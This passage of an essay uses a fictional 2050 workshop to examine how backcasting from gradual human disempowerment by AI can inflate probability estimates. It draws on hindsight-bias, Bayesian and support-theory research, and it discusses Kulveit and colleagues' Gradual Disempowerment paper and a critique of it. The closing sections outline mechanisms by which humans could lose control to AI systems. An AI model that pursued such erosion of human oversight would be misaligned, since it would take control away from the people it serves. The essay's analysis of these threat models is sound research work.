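These tasks had correct answers, so the experimenters could tell that thinking had helped. But Lombrozo also reports that asking people to explain can impair their learning when there is no broad pattern to find, because explaining leads them to look for one.

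Both arguments can be right about the same workshop. The members may find good reasons to expect disempowerment but still end up with a worse estimate because they didn't look for reasons to expect anything else. If the organiser can predict that estimates will rise for whichever ending she assigns, the rise can't all be learning, because someone who expects further thought to raise her estimate on average should raise it already.

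### What a real outcome can teach

Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from hearing how an event turned out. He imagined a judge who has seen four wars just like the one between the British and the Gurkhas, with the Gurkhas winning two. If the judge then hears of another Gurkha victory, he can properly raise his estimate of their chances above 50%. A simple count would give three out of five, or 60%. He might also learn from the result which facts matter, such as how much the British suffered from heat and cold. But Fischhoff suspected that much of what people take to be the wisdom of hindsight is not learning of this kind. He also conceded that there is no unequivocal way to assign a probability to a unique event, so it is hard to say how much his students should have changed their estimates.

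In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that the change is generally permissible and sometimes required. His example is a juror who must judge how probable a derailment was, given what the railway knew about a dangerous stretch of track. She can't be certain that she has weighed that evidence correctly. If a train did derail, this suggests that any mistake she made was more likely to be an underestimate.

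Suppose she thinks the evidence supports a probability of either 2% or 8% and considers the two equally likely, so her estimate is 5%. A derailment is four times as likely if 8% is the right figure, so after learning of one she should give that figure an 80% chance of being right and the other 20%. Her estimate rises to 6.8%.

This shows that a rise can be reasonable, but not that a rise of any size is. Misremembering the earlier estimate is still an error, as when a juror who wrote down 5% later remembers writing 15%.

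Courts have traditionally tried to limit the influence of outcomes on juries. The law essay *Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision, and that courts need a way to decide how much weight to give it.

These arguments apply only to outcomes that have happened. If the juror supposes a derailment, she can work out that her estimate would rise to 6.8%, but she can equally suppose that the train arrived safely, which would lower it to about 4.9%. Until she knows which happened, her estimate should stay at 5%. The workshop's members are also only supposing an outcome, so their estimates should not change either.

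### Bayes' rule and the number a backcast leaves out

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Let D stand for gradual human disempowerment, and E for today's evidence, for example that companies are handing more decisions to AI systems and that regulators are struggling to keep up. The rule is:

P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(E given D) × P(D) + P(E given not D) × P(not D)]

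P(D) is the *prior*, the probability of disempowerment before someone takes the evidence into account. P(D given E) is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards.

Suppose the prior probability of disempowerment is 0.10, and today's evidence has a probability of 0.8 if disempowerment is coming and 0.7 if it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 are heading for disempowerment, and 80 of these contain the evidence. Of the other 900 worlds, 630 contain it. So 80 of the 710 worlds with the evidence, or about 11%, are heading for disempowerment.

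The table keeps the prior at 0.10 and the first probability at 0.8, and changes only the probability of the evidence if disempowerment isn't coming.

| Probability of the evidence if disempowerment isn't coming | Calculation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) | 31% |
| 0.7 | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.63) | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72) | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.81) | 9% |

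The same evidence can triple the probability of disempowerment, leave it unchanged or slightly lower it. A backcast helps people estimate the 0.8, because they start from disempowerment and ask what would have come before it. It doesn't prompt them to estimate the number in the first column. For that, they would have to start from a 2050 in which people can still overrule AI systems, and ask whether companies in the 2020s would have been handing over decisions in that world too.

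A more thorough backcast can't make up for this. Suppose the group became certain that every world heading for disempowerment would contain today's evidence, so the 0.8 became 1. If the other probability is 0.7, the posterior would still be only about 14%.

The members could also count the same news twice, by treating the 10% they arrived with as the prior and then raising it because of news they had read before the workshop. Their 10% probably takes most of that news into account already.

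The rule also shows how a one-sided search for reasons can mislead people who reason correctly at each step. Suppose there are six considerations the members haven't thought of. Three favour disempowerment, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and three count against it equally strongly. Someone who found all six would stay at 10%, but finding only the first three would raise their estimate to about 27%, and finding only the other three would lower it to about 3%. Even if all six considerations are sound, it is a mistake to treat three from one side as the result of a balanced search.

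### Many routes to one ending

Humans could lose their influence without anything in the workshop's detailed history happening, including the tax system that nobody can run. That history's low probability is therefore not enough reason for a sceptic to reject the ending. The probability of an ending is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, provided no future counts under more than one route.

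In the invented example of 100 futures, 10 ended in gradual disempowerment, and 2 of those followed the workshop's full history. The table, also using invented numbers, sorts the other 8 by the route that took away most of humans' influence.

| Route to gradual disempowerment | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The workshop's history, ending with the failed attempt to undo the changes | 2 |
| Armed forces hand command decisions to AI to keep up with rivals, and civilian leaders gradually lose control of them | 1 |
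| People rely on AI for news and advice until AI systems largely determine what they want from politics | 2 |
| All other routes, including ones nobody has thought of | 5 |
| Total | 10 |

Gradual disempowerment has a probability of 10%, though no named route to it has a probability above 2%. Suppose someone proves that the workshop's history can't happen, for instance because the law will always require enough human tax officials. This removes 2 of the 100 futures. If the rest keep their relative probabilities, 8 of the remaining 98 end in gradual disempowerment, so its probability falls only from 10% to about 8%.

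The probabilities of different routes to disempowerment can be added only if the routes don't overlap. If two routes each have a probability of 4%, but 3% of futures contain both, the probability of at least one is 5%, not 8%. A team that collects many similar stories about disempowerment and adds their probabilities could easily get a total that is far too high.

Finding a new route to disempowerment doesn't always justify a higher estimate either. Suppose a member puts the total probability at 10%, including 5% for routes she hasn't thought of. If she then discovers a route with a probability of 1%, she can take it out of the 5% and leave the total at 10%. She should raise the total only if the discovery suggests that she set aside too little. Even then, she may also have set aside too little for unforeseen ways humans could keep control, since there are many ways that could happen.

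### Whether a good explanation is evidence

A member might defend her higher estimate by saying that the history explains so well what companies are doing today. Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. Marc Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, describes its core claim as the view that how well a hypothesis explains things is sometimes a reason to give it more credence. Darwin argued this way for natural selection, saying that a false theory could hardly explain so many large classes of facts so well.

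But Darwin was explaining facts that people had observed. Nobody has observed the workshop's ending, so explaining it well isn't evidence for anything. The member needs a claim about the present, such as that competition forces companies to hand decisions to AI. She can then ask whether this claim explains today's evidence better than rival claims do, and how likely the ending would be if the claim were true.

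Even for observed facts, philosophers disagree about whether explanatory quality adds anything. In *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, William Roche and Elliott Sober argue that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people over 50 were heavy smokers before that age, but 70% of those who got lung cancer after 50 were. If all we know about Joe is that he got lung cancer after 50, there is a 70% chance that he had been a heavy smoker. Then we learn that if Joe smoked, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober hold that the estimate should stay at 70%, because the frequencies already settle it. In symbols, where H is the hypothesis, O the observation and X the claim that H would explain O if both were true:

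P(H given O and X) = P(H given O)

The statistician R. A. Fisher proposed that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and cancer. If so, Joe's smoking wouldn't explain his cancer, but the frequencies would be the same, and so would the estimate. Roche and Sober agree that it matters for other purposes which theory is true. If smoking causes cancer, persuading people to stop should reduce cancer rates, but if Fisher was right, it would make no difference.

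Nevin Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, replies that the frequencies are evidence about Joe only if smoking and cancer are causally connected in some way. If the pattern in the sample was a fluke, Joe's cancer is no evidence about whether he smoked, and the estimate should fall back to 30%. Suppose, to simplify, that there is a 25% chance of a fluke. The estimate is then 60%, and learning that smoking causes cancer raises it to 70% by ruling out the fluke. Learning that Fisher's gene explains the pattern would also rule out the fluke, so the increase depends on there being some causal connection, not on smoking causing cancer. Climenhaga accepts that the increase shrinks as the sample grows.

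Lange argues that even Roche and Sober's example depends on beliefs about explanation. If Joe were an extraterrestrial, nobody would apply human smoking rates to him, because whatever made him smoke would presumably be quite different from what makes humans smoke. People apply those rates to an ordinary Joe because they assume that similar causes affect him. Roche and Sober have since defended their claim, and two stronger versions of it, against earlier criticisms by Lange.

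Climenhaga and Lange have the stronger argument when data are scarce, as they are here, because nobody has a large sample of societies that gave AI systems control over their decisions. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier technologies has to assume that similar causes are at work, and a good explanation of how those technologies changed society can help justify or undermine that assumption.

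That still doesn't justify raising a probability further because the story is satisfying. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen criticised a version of inference to the best explanation in which people apply Bayes' rule and then raise the probability further if the hypothesis explains the evidence well. A workshop member who calculated 11% and then went up to 16% because the history explained so much would be doing this. Climenhaga considers this version an uncharitable reading of inference to the best explanation, but he also thinks that such a rule makes people's probabilities incoherent. *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?* argues that some qualities philosophers prize in explanations are merely informational, meaning they make a hypothesis more informative without making it more probable.

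How good people find an explanation may also depend little on the statistics. Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gave 237 people short reports of invented studies. In one, high blood pressure was more common among people who drank several cups of coffee a day. The difference was either large (48% against 13%, for example) or small (25% against 22%), and the report used either "causes" or "is associated with". Participants rated the hypothesis from 1 to 7 on four questions, including whether it was a good explanation of the results.

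For hypotheses that people already found credible, the average rating across the four questions was 5.08 with a large difference and 5.03 with a small one. The word "causes" had a much bigger effect, raising the average from 4.74 to 5.32. A history full of causal language could therefore seem well supported regardless of the evidence for it.

In a second experiment, with 671 students, Colombo and colleagues described a single event with exactly two possible explanations, such as a white ball that came from one of two urns. Here the statistics strongly affected how good an explanation seemed. Naming both explanations may have helped students use the statistics, which would be a reason to show the workshop all four states of 2050. But the urn problem also differed from the first experiment in concerning a single event and stating all the relevant chances.

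### How to tell learning from an artefact

Some checks can help to show whether a higher estimate reflects learning, although none of them can show that the estimate is correct.

The most direct test is to spend as much effort on the rival endings. If a group's estimate of gradual disempowerment rises from 10% to 16% after two hours working on that ending, the members can spend two hours on each of the other three endings and estimate again. If the figure returns to about 10%, most of the rise came from having worked on only one ending. If it stays at 16%, they may have learned something, although equal time doesn't guarantee equally good explanations.

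The members should also give probabilities for all four states, and these should add up to 100% before and after the exercise. In experiments, people's totals often exceed 100% when they judge each possibility separately. Suppose a member starts with 10% for gradual disempowerment, 5% for abrupt loss of control, 50% for continued human control and 35% for AI that remains limited. Afterwards she raises the first two to 15% and 8% and leaves the others unchanged. Her total is now 108%, so she has to decide which of the other states has become less likely, and why. However, she could pass this check without thinking by scaling all four numbers down.

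Another check is to vary the order. Half the members, chosen at random, could explain disempowerment first and continued human control second, while the other half do the reverse. If they are learning, the order shouldn't matter, because doubling and then halving the odds gives the same result as halving and then doubling them. If those who explained disempowerment last give it 18% on average and the others give it 11%, the order has probably affected their judgement. But with only five people in each half, a gap of this size could be chance, so the organiser would need to repeat the exercise with more groups.

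Finally, a member who raises her estimate should be able to name the new consideration behind the change, and a judge who wasn't at the workshop should accept it. "Governments may pay less attention to voters when they no longer depend on taxing wages" would count if she hadn't thought of it before, but "It feels more real now" would not. The judge should see the consideration without the history around it, since Tešić and Hahn found that receiving an explanation can itself make people more confident. The judge should then estimate how likely such a loss of attention would be in worlds heading for disempowerment and in worlds that are not. If the two probabilities are about the same, the consideration may be new and true but gives no reason to raise the estimate.

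This last requirement could reject some real learning. The people who tilted the cups answered correctly from knowledge they couldn't state. The experimenters could check those answers against how water pours, but we have no such check for a feeling about 2050. A member who can't name a reason therefore has little basis for keeping the higher estimate.

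## How alternatives drop out of view and what brings them back

When the workshop's members work back from gradual disempowerment, they can only find events that lead to it. Even a group with no psychological bias would have this problem, because the task leaves out every future that ends differently.

A small tree with two branch points shows how much the task leaves out. The first is whether most large companies let AI systems make their everyday management decisions by 2035. If they do, the second is whether governments keep enough trained staff to work without AI. The table sorts the same 100 invented futures by branch, and the numbers for the second branch point are also invented.

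| Branch | Gradual disempowerment | Abrupt loss of control | Humans keep control | AI remains limited | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hand over decisions, governments keep their staff | 1 | 1 | 42 | 2 | 46 |
| Companies hand over decisions, governments lose their staff | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Companies don't hand over decisions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 32 | 40 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 50 | 35 | 100 |

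A group that assumes gradual disempowerment sees only the first column. It will probably notice that governments lose their staff in 8 of those 10 futures, and rightly think this matters. But nothing in the task prompts it to consider the 42 futures in which companies hand over decisions, governments keep their staff, and humans stay in control.

Someone reasoning forward from the present would meet those futures at the second branch point, where she has to ask how often governments keep their staff. They do in 46 of the 60 futures. She could also see how much this branch matters, since 8 of the 14 futures in which governments lose their staff end in gradual disempowerment (57%), compared with 1 of the 46 in which they keep them (2%). The backcast can't provide these percentages because they depend on the other columns.

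The group could still look at the other columns after finishing its history. But once people are considering one outcome, they often give the alternatives too little weight.

### How a stated outcome changes the starting point

Koriat and colleagues studied this with word associations, in which people see a word and say the first word that comes to mind. Researchers have collected many people's answers, so they can check an estimate of how often "chimney" prompts "smoke" against the real figure.

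In the first experiment, 30 students saw 45 pairs of words and estimated what percentage of people would answer the first word with the second. Their estimates averaged 49.6%, but the correct average was 9.4%.

| How often the first word prompts the second | Actual percentage | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8.4 |
| Occasionally | 4.4 | 62.1 |
| Often | 23.9 | 78.3 |

Every student's average estimate was too high. The students could still tell common answers from rare ones fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.64 between their estimates and the actual percentages. But even a weak link between two words pushed the average estimate above 60%.

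Koriat and his co-authors attribute much of this to backward activation. When people see "cheese" alone, they may think of mice, crackers or milk. When they see it next to "cheddar", they think of kinds of cheese, and "cheddar" then seems an obvious answer.

The fourth experiment tested this idea with word pairs that are strongly associated in only one direction. For example, 92% of people answer "cheddar" with "cheese", but only 5% answer "cheese" with "cheddar". In the strong direction, students estimated that 81.1% of people would answer with the paired word, when 59.9% actually did. In the weak direction, they estimated 64.0%, when only 2.0% did.

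Some of that gap could arise because an estimate of a very small number has more room to be too high than too low. But estimates for unrelated words averaged only 8.1%, so this can't explain the whole gap.

The same word can make two rival answers both seem likely. In their third experiment, Koriat and colleagues took 20 words and asked one group to estimate how often people give the most common answer to each word, and another group how often people give the second most common. The two estimates added up to 142.9% on average, although the two answers together made up only 39.5% of real responses. When 20 other students each judged both answers, their totals still averaged 128.8%.

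The researchers then tried to make students think of alternatives. The table shows the average estimates for pairs in the weak direction, where the correct figure was 2.0%. Each group had 20 students.

| What the students did before estimating | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.0 |
| Gave their own answer to the first word, then saw the pair | 47.1 |
| Gave two answers of their own, then saw the pair | 44.1 |
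| Saw the pair, then gave two other answers | 55.8 |

A student who has just responded to "cheese" with "mouse" has good evidence that not everyone says "cheddar". Giving their own answer first somewhat lowered students' estimates of how many people would give the stated word, but the estimates were still more than 20 times too high. In the second experiment, students estimated how many people would give some other answer. Their estimates implied that 55.7% would give the stated word, but the actual figure was 14.1%.

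Forecasts about society are unlikely to be this inflated. The students may have partly judged how well the words went together, and they probably didn't realise how many different answers a word can prompt (about 26 on average in the third experiment). Koriat and his co-authors acknowledge that their task is remote from most everyday predictions. Their experiments are better evidence that people neglect rival outcomes than of how much that neglect raises their estimates.

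### Explaining a second outcome

Hirt and Markman had much more success by asking people to explain a second outcome as well. Earlier experiments had mostly used the opposite outcome. In 1984, for example, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling people to consider the opposite helped, but warning them about bias and telling them to be unbiased did not. Hirt and Markman wanted to know whether the second outcome had to be the opposite of the first.

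Their first study returned to the question of whether risk-takers make better firefighters. The 307 students read about the same two firefighters, whose answers showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Students then rated the relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). Those who had explained nothing averaged 8.2, those who had explained why risk-takers succeed averaged 10.1, and those who had explained why risk-takers fail averaged 5.9.

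Students who had explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they had explained. Those who explained success and then no relationship averaged 8.4, and those who explained failure and then no relationship averaged 8.2. They don't seem to have settled midway between the separate effects of the two explanations, which would have given about 9.1 and 7.0.

The second study used two invented high-school football teams and 548 students. Some students explained both a close win and a convincing win by the same team, in either order. Even this removed the bias from their predictions, although they still remembered more facts in favour of that team than other students did. This is further evidence against a simple availability account, in which biased memories should produce biased predictions.

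Surprisingly, a second explanation for the same winner helped. Before students wrote it, the experimenters reminded them that nobody knew the real result yet, while students who gave only one explanation did maths problems instead. The reminder may have contributed to the improvement.

The third study did not include this reminder with the second explanation. Hirt and Markman recruited 115 volunteers who followed baseball and asked them about the 1993 season in a division of seven teams. Most explained why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some then explained why another team might. Everyone estimated the Expos' chances.

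| What the volunteers explained | Estimated chance that the Expos finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| The Expos | 68.6% |
| The Expos, then the Cardinals | 45.3% |
| The Expos, then the Cubs | 51.4% |
| The Expos, then another team of their choice | 45.1% |
| The Expos, then the Marlins | 64.5% |

Explaining a second team removed most or all of the bias, except when that team was the Florida Marlins. The Marlins were playing their first season, and volunteers who had explained nothing expected them to finish last. Explaining a second outcome can therefore reduce the bias even if that outcome isn't the opposite of the first, but only if people find it plausible.

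Explaining a plausible rival also seems to have made people think of other teams. Volunteers who had explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs gave the Philadelphia Phillies an average rank of about 2, compared with about 3.2 among those who had explained a win by only the Expos, or by only the Expos and the Marlins. None of these groups had explained a Phillies win, but the Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

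The members of the 2050 workshop may disagree about which rival outcomes are plausible. A member who thinks AI will obviously transform the economy may get little from explaining a world in which AI remains limited, and should start with one in which humans keep control. Far-fetched rivals might even do harm, because in six other experiments, adding implausible options often made the main outcome seem more likely. The effect appeared in bets and non-numerical ratings, but not reliably in numerical estimates.

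### Why one set of experiments worked and the other didn't

Hirt and Markman called volunteers unbiased when their estimates returned to the level given by people who had explained nothing. Koriat and colleagues used a harder test, comparing estimates with the correct answer.

The volunteers who had explained nothing may also have been too confident in the Expos. They gave the Expos a 45.9% chance but ranked the Phillies slightly higher on average. If they had given the Phillies the same chance, only about 8% would have been left for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible. Being asked about the Expos may have been enough to raise their estimates, and that effect can remain even when a second explanation removes the effect of the first.

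Explaining an alternative also takes more thought than naming one. Koriat and his co-authors suggest that explaining prompts people to reason deliberately, which can correct their first impression. Saying "mouse" gives a student an example of another answer but no argument about how common other answers are. So reading the names of the four states to the workshop would probably help less than having the members explain how each could come about.

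The order of the tasks might also matter, but it can't be the main reason. Hirt and Markman's volunteers explained the rival last, while in two of the word experiments the stated word came last and may have pushed the students' own answers out of mind. But estimates also stayed high when students saw the pair first and then gave two other answers.

### When the remedy backfires

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), used Fischhoff's passage about the British and the Gurkhas to test whether listing ten alternatives helps more than explaining one.

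In their second experiment, 79 students estimated how probable one side's victory had been. Most had read that this side won, and some of them first listed ways the other side could have won.

| What the students read and did | Estimated probability of that victory |
|---|---|
| Did not read who won | 48.3% |
| Read who won | 58.2% |
| Read who won, then tried to list 2 alternatives | 54.3% |
| Read who won, then tried to list 10 alternatives | 68.0% |

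Trying to list ten alternatives made the reported victory seem more probable. Students gave this task a median difficulty rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for listing two. Like the people who struggled to recall 12 childhood events, they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few examples to find.

Listing two alternatives was less harmful, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped. The drop from 58.2% to 54.3% was not statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 students.

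In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz found the same problem when people listed 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have ended differently. The problem disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. An organiser could therefore tell the workshop that rival histories of 2050 are hard to write because nobody knows enough about the period, and that the difficulty is weak evidence of how likely those histories are. It would be simpler not to ask for a set number of histories.

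Warnings don't seem to be enough either. Arkes and colleagues (1988) report that describing hindsight bias to people and urging them to avoid it had not worked. Accountability may work better. Hirt and Markman cite a 1995 experiment in which people expected to have their judgements compared with experts' and to justify them to others. These people did not interpret evidence in favour of what they already believed.

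More intensive training also shows some promise. Sellier and colleagues (2019) studied training games that combine warnings with personal feedback and repeated practice. Trained people made better decisions in a later case exercise, apparently because they looked less for evidence that confirmed their first idea. A five-minute talk about bias at the start of a workshop is unlikely to have the same effect.

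### Why the totals rise above 100%

People can also take alternatives too seriously. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios. The economist Bryan Caplan, summarising the results on Econlib (2006), wrote that the exercise led them to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen.

The exercise most affected "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, when they judged their own specialism. He generally found foxes to be better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Hedgehogs did better in this exercise because they dismissed the odd scenarios, but that is not a reason to imitate them in general. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone differently.

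In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock said that scenarios can make people give too much probability to too many possibilities, until the total exceeds 100%. *Support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, explains how this can happen. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a description has *support*, the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B, then:

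Judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

The theory also holds that a general description tends to have less support than a list of its parts. "Death from unnatural causes" brings fewer possibilities to mind than "death from homicide, a car accident, or some other unnatural cause". "Something else happens" is an even vaguer description.

Suppose a workshop member's support for the four states is 10, 5, 50 and 35 when all four are listed. The organiser then asks about one state at a time and groups the other three as "something else", which gets only half the total support those three would get if listed separately.

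| State in 2050 | Support | Support for "something else" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual human disempowerment | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Abrupt loss of control to AI | 5 | 47.5 | 10% |
| Humans keep control of widely used AI | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| AI remains limited in its role | 35 | 32.5 | 52% |

The probabilities add up to about 146%, even though the member used the same formula each time. Suppose the group then describes three detailed routes to gradual disempowerment. Support for that outcome rises from 10 to 15, and its judged probability rises from 18% to 25% (15 out of 60). Foxes may have been especially vulnerable to this effect in their own field because they knew enough to think of many routes to each outcome.

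Support theory explains the inflation by how people describe the outcomes, while backward activation explains it by how people see the starting conditions. The workshop could produce both effects. According to Koriat and colleagues, Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and Stasney found in 1997 that people gave four candidates an average probability of 60% each, when the average should have been 25%. But when the evidence for every candidate was weak, the probabilities added up to less than 100%.

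Having people spread exactly 100% over all the outcomes corrects the total but may not improve the forecast. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), Beidi Hu and Joseph Simmons asked people how likely every possible outcome was, for example in upcoming sports games. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, this usually made people more overconfident in their predictions, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed.

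### A procedure for the workshop

These findings suggest a procedure with four steps, though researchers have tested only parts of it and never the whole.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Before hearing any ending, each member privately records a probability for all four states. | Untested as a remedy. In the 1983 football experiment, people who had formed an impression before explaining showed little bias, but Hu and Simmons's results suggest that this step could entrench existing beliefs. |
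| 2. Members spend as long explaining each rival as they spent on the assigned ending, with no quota of reasons. | Partly tested. Hirt and Markman found that explaining one plausible rival removes most or all of the effect of the first explanation. Nobody has tested it with distant futures. |
| 3. Members go through the tree from the present, estimating at each branch point what could happen next. | Untested in this form. Koehler found in 1994 that people who produced their own hypotheses before predicting considered more alternatives and were less overconfident. |
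| 4. People who did not write the history estimate the probabilities at the same branch points. | Untested. |

Suppose a member starts with the same probabilities as in the tree, including 10% for gradual disempowerment. She raises this to 18% after two hours on the history, then lowers it to 13% after explaining the three rivals.

She then works forward through the tree. She still thinks there is a 60% chance that companies will hand over their everyday decisions. Before the workshop, she would have put the chance that governments then lose their trained staff at 23%. She raises this to 30% because a colleague who works in a tax office told the group that few people there can still do the calculations without software. She leaves her other estimates unchanged.

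| Path to gradual disempowerment | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hand over decisions, governments lose their staff | 60% × 30% × 57% | 10.3% |
| Companies hand over decisions, governments keep their staff | 60% × 70% × 2% | 0.8% |
| Companies don't hand over decisions | 40% × 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Total | | 12.1% |

The tree gives about 12%, and the two extra points come from one new fact. Nothing in the tree supports the 18% she reached after writing the history. If she still prefers a figure well above 12%, she has to say which estimate in the tree is too low or which route it leaves out.

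The tree can't correct a bad estimate at a branch point, and two hours of writing about disempowerment may have influenced the member's 30%. To check, the organiser can give the tax official's information, without the history, to five people who weren't at the workshop and ask them how likely governments are to lose their staff. If they also say about 30%, the information is probably persuasive without the history. If they say 23%, the member should ask herself what she knows that they don't.

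## Reasoning back from human disempowerment

The 2050 workshop is fictional, but researchers do write about how humans could lose control of their societies to AI, and readers form opinions from what they write. A sceptic could use the psychological experiments to argue that these opinions are inflated:

1. People who reason back from human disempowerment treat it as true while they work.
2. Treating an outcome as true raises people's confidence in it.
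3. The rise does not track evidence.
4. The effect carries over to experts, and to outcomes that are slow and diffuse.
5. So the beliefs about disempowerment that people form in this way are too high.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises. Even if all four are true and the exercise raises estimates for a bad reason, an estimate that started far too low could still end up too low. The argument also applies only to people who reasoned back from the ending, so before using it against a particular paper or scenario, the sceptic has to find out how its authors reached their view.

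### How far the experiments reach

The workshop's organiser tells the members to treat disempowerment as true, but they may not. Miami fans who had to think of a Notre Dame win as something that had already happened did not come to expect one. Similarly, people who are sure that AI will never matter much may do the exercise without treating disempowerment as true.

The evidence that explaining an outcome raises confidence in it is strongest for people who have no settled opinion and explain one outcome they find plausible, like the baseball followers who explained how the Expos might finish first. Explaining gradual disempowerment may not have the same effect, because it is hard to picture. Students who tried to picture an inflamed liver ended up less worried about the illness. Similarly, a group that struggles to describe how disempowerment came about might lower its estimate of the probability.

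Part of the rise probably doesn't track evidence, since the students' football forecasts moved towards whichever result they had explained. But a workshop member may also hear something new and relevant, such as the tax official's remark about the software. The sceptic would have to show how much of the rise remains after accounting for such facts.

The closest evidence on experts is Tetlock's finding that working through scenarios led specialists to give too much probability to too many possibilities. Expertise did not protect them, and the most flexible thinkers did worst in their own field. However, his experts considered several scenarios rather than a single assigned ending. An AI researcher who has held the same estimate for years may also show little bias, like the people in the 1983 football experiment who had already formed an impression.

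The experiments differ most from the workshop in the kind of outcome they used. Their outcomes were clear, such as a team winning or losing, or a war ending in one of four ways. The workshop's outcome was humans losing "effective influence". Nobody could name the date on which that happens, and two people could look at the same society and disagree about whether it has.

This creates a source of error that a football game doesn't have. Suppose a member gives disempowerment 10% at the start, thinking of a world where nobody can overrule the AI systems. After two hours of writing about ministers who follow AI advice, she gives it 18%, because she has broadened the event to include worlds where ministers could overrule the advice but rarely bother. The organiser can prevent this by having everyone write down beforehand what would count as disempowerment, for example that a parliament tries to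 withdraw AI from the tax system and can't.

The experimenters also usually asked for a judgement soon after the task. A researcher may spend years on a scenario, hearing objections and revising it, and the effect of explaining it could fade or grow over that time.

The inflation argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a higher estimate from someone who has just spent an afternoon explaining only disempowerment, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a view that someone reached over years or by a different kind of reasoning.

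### An argument from mechanisms

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to seize power. They claim that these three social systems broadly give people what they want today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think the systems' dependence on human work and thought is a less visible but more important reason.

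People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their labour, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what they want. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP in the United States, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI systems did most of the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers. Companies that kept strict human oversight would fall behind faster rivals. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would make them even easier to replace.

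States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. Human soldiers and police can also refuse an order or let a government fall, which a government with automated forces would have less reason to fear.

Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems that create ideas and pass them on to each other could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

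Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another could move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would gain power over citizens, who would depend on it for money, just as it stopped needing them to fund it.

The paper reasons forward from present conditions. For the economy, culture and the state in turn, it describes how the system works today, what AI could change and why people would adopt it, and only then what the result might look like. It describes two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

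Readers can't tell from the order of a finished paper whether its authors had the ending in mind from the start. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy noted that some backcasters also write forward towards an ending they have already chosen. It is more useful to check whether the authors ask where else the same mechanisms could lead.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks they don't ask this enough. He objects that their paper contains only feedback that makes the problem worse, and that it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and provoke counter-movements, and he expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. There would then be more possible futures than the paper describes.

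The word "only" is too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and they propose measures such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. But they mostly discuss why opposition might fail and don't estimate how often it would succeed.

In the tree with invented numbers, companies hand over decisions and governments lose their trained staff in 14 of the 100 futures. If public opposition persuaded governments to keep their staff in half of those 14, and everything else about each branch stayed the same, the probability of gradual disempowerment would fall from 10% to about 6%.

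Opposition wouldn't necessarily lower the risk, though. Jedlička himself argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause major social disruption. A government that felt threatened by such unrest might hand more of its policing to AI systems. His objection is a good reason to consider more endings, but it doesn't show which of them becomes more likely.

Readers of the paper can also overestimate the probability of disempowerment without any backcasting. Two of its six core claims are conditional: if these systems rely less on humans, they may drift away from what humans want, and if they drift far enough, humans will probably end up disempowered. A reader who accepts both claims still needs to know how likely the conditions are. In the tree, governments lose their staff in only 14% of futures, and 57% of those futures end in gradual disempowerment.

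Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and quote a personal estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He saw a 50% chance that, once AI had reached general abilities, humanity would gradually cede control to it in a way that led to extinction. Forecasters can use the mechanisms to identify which quantities to estimate, but not to derive Critch's 50% or any other probability.

### A story written one period at a time

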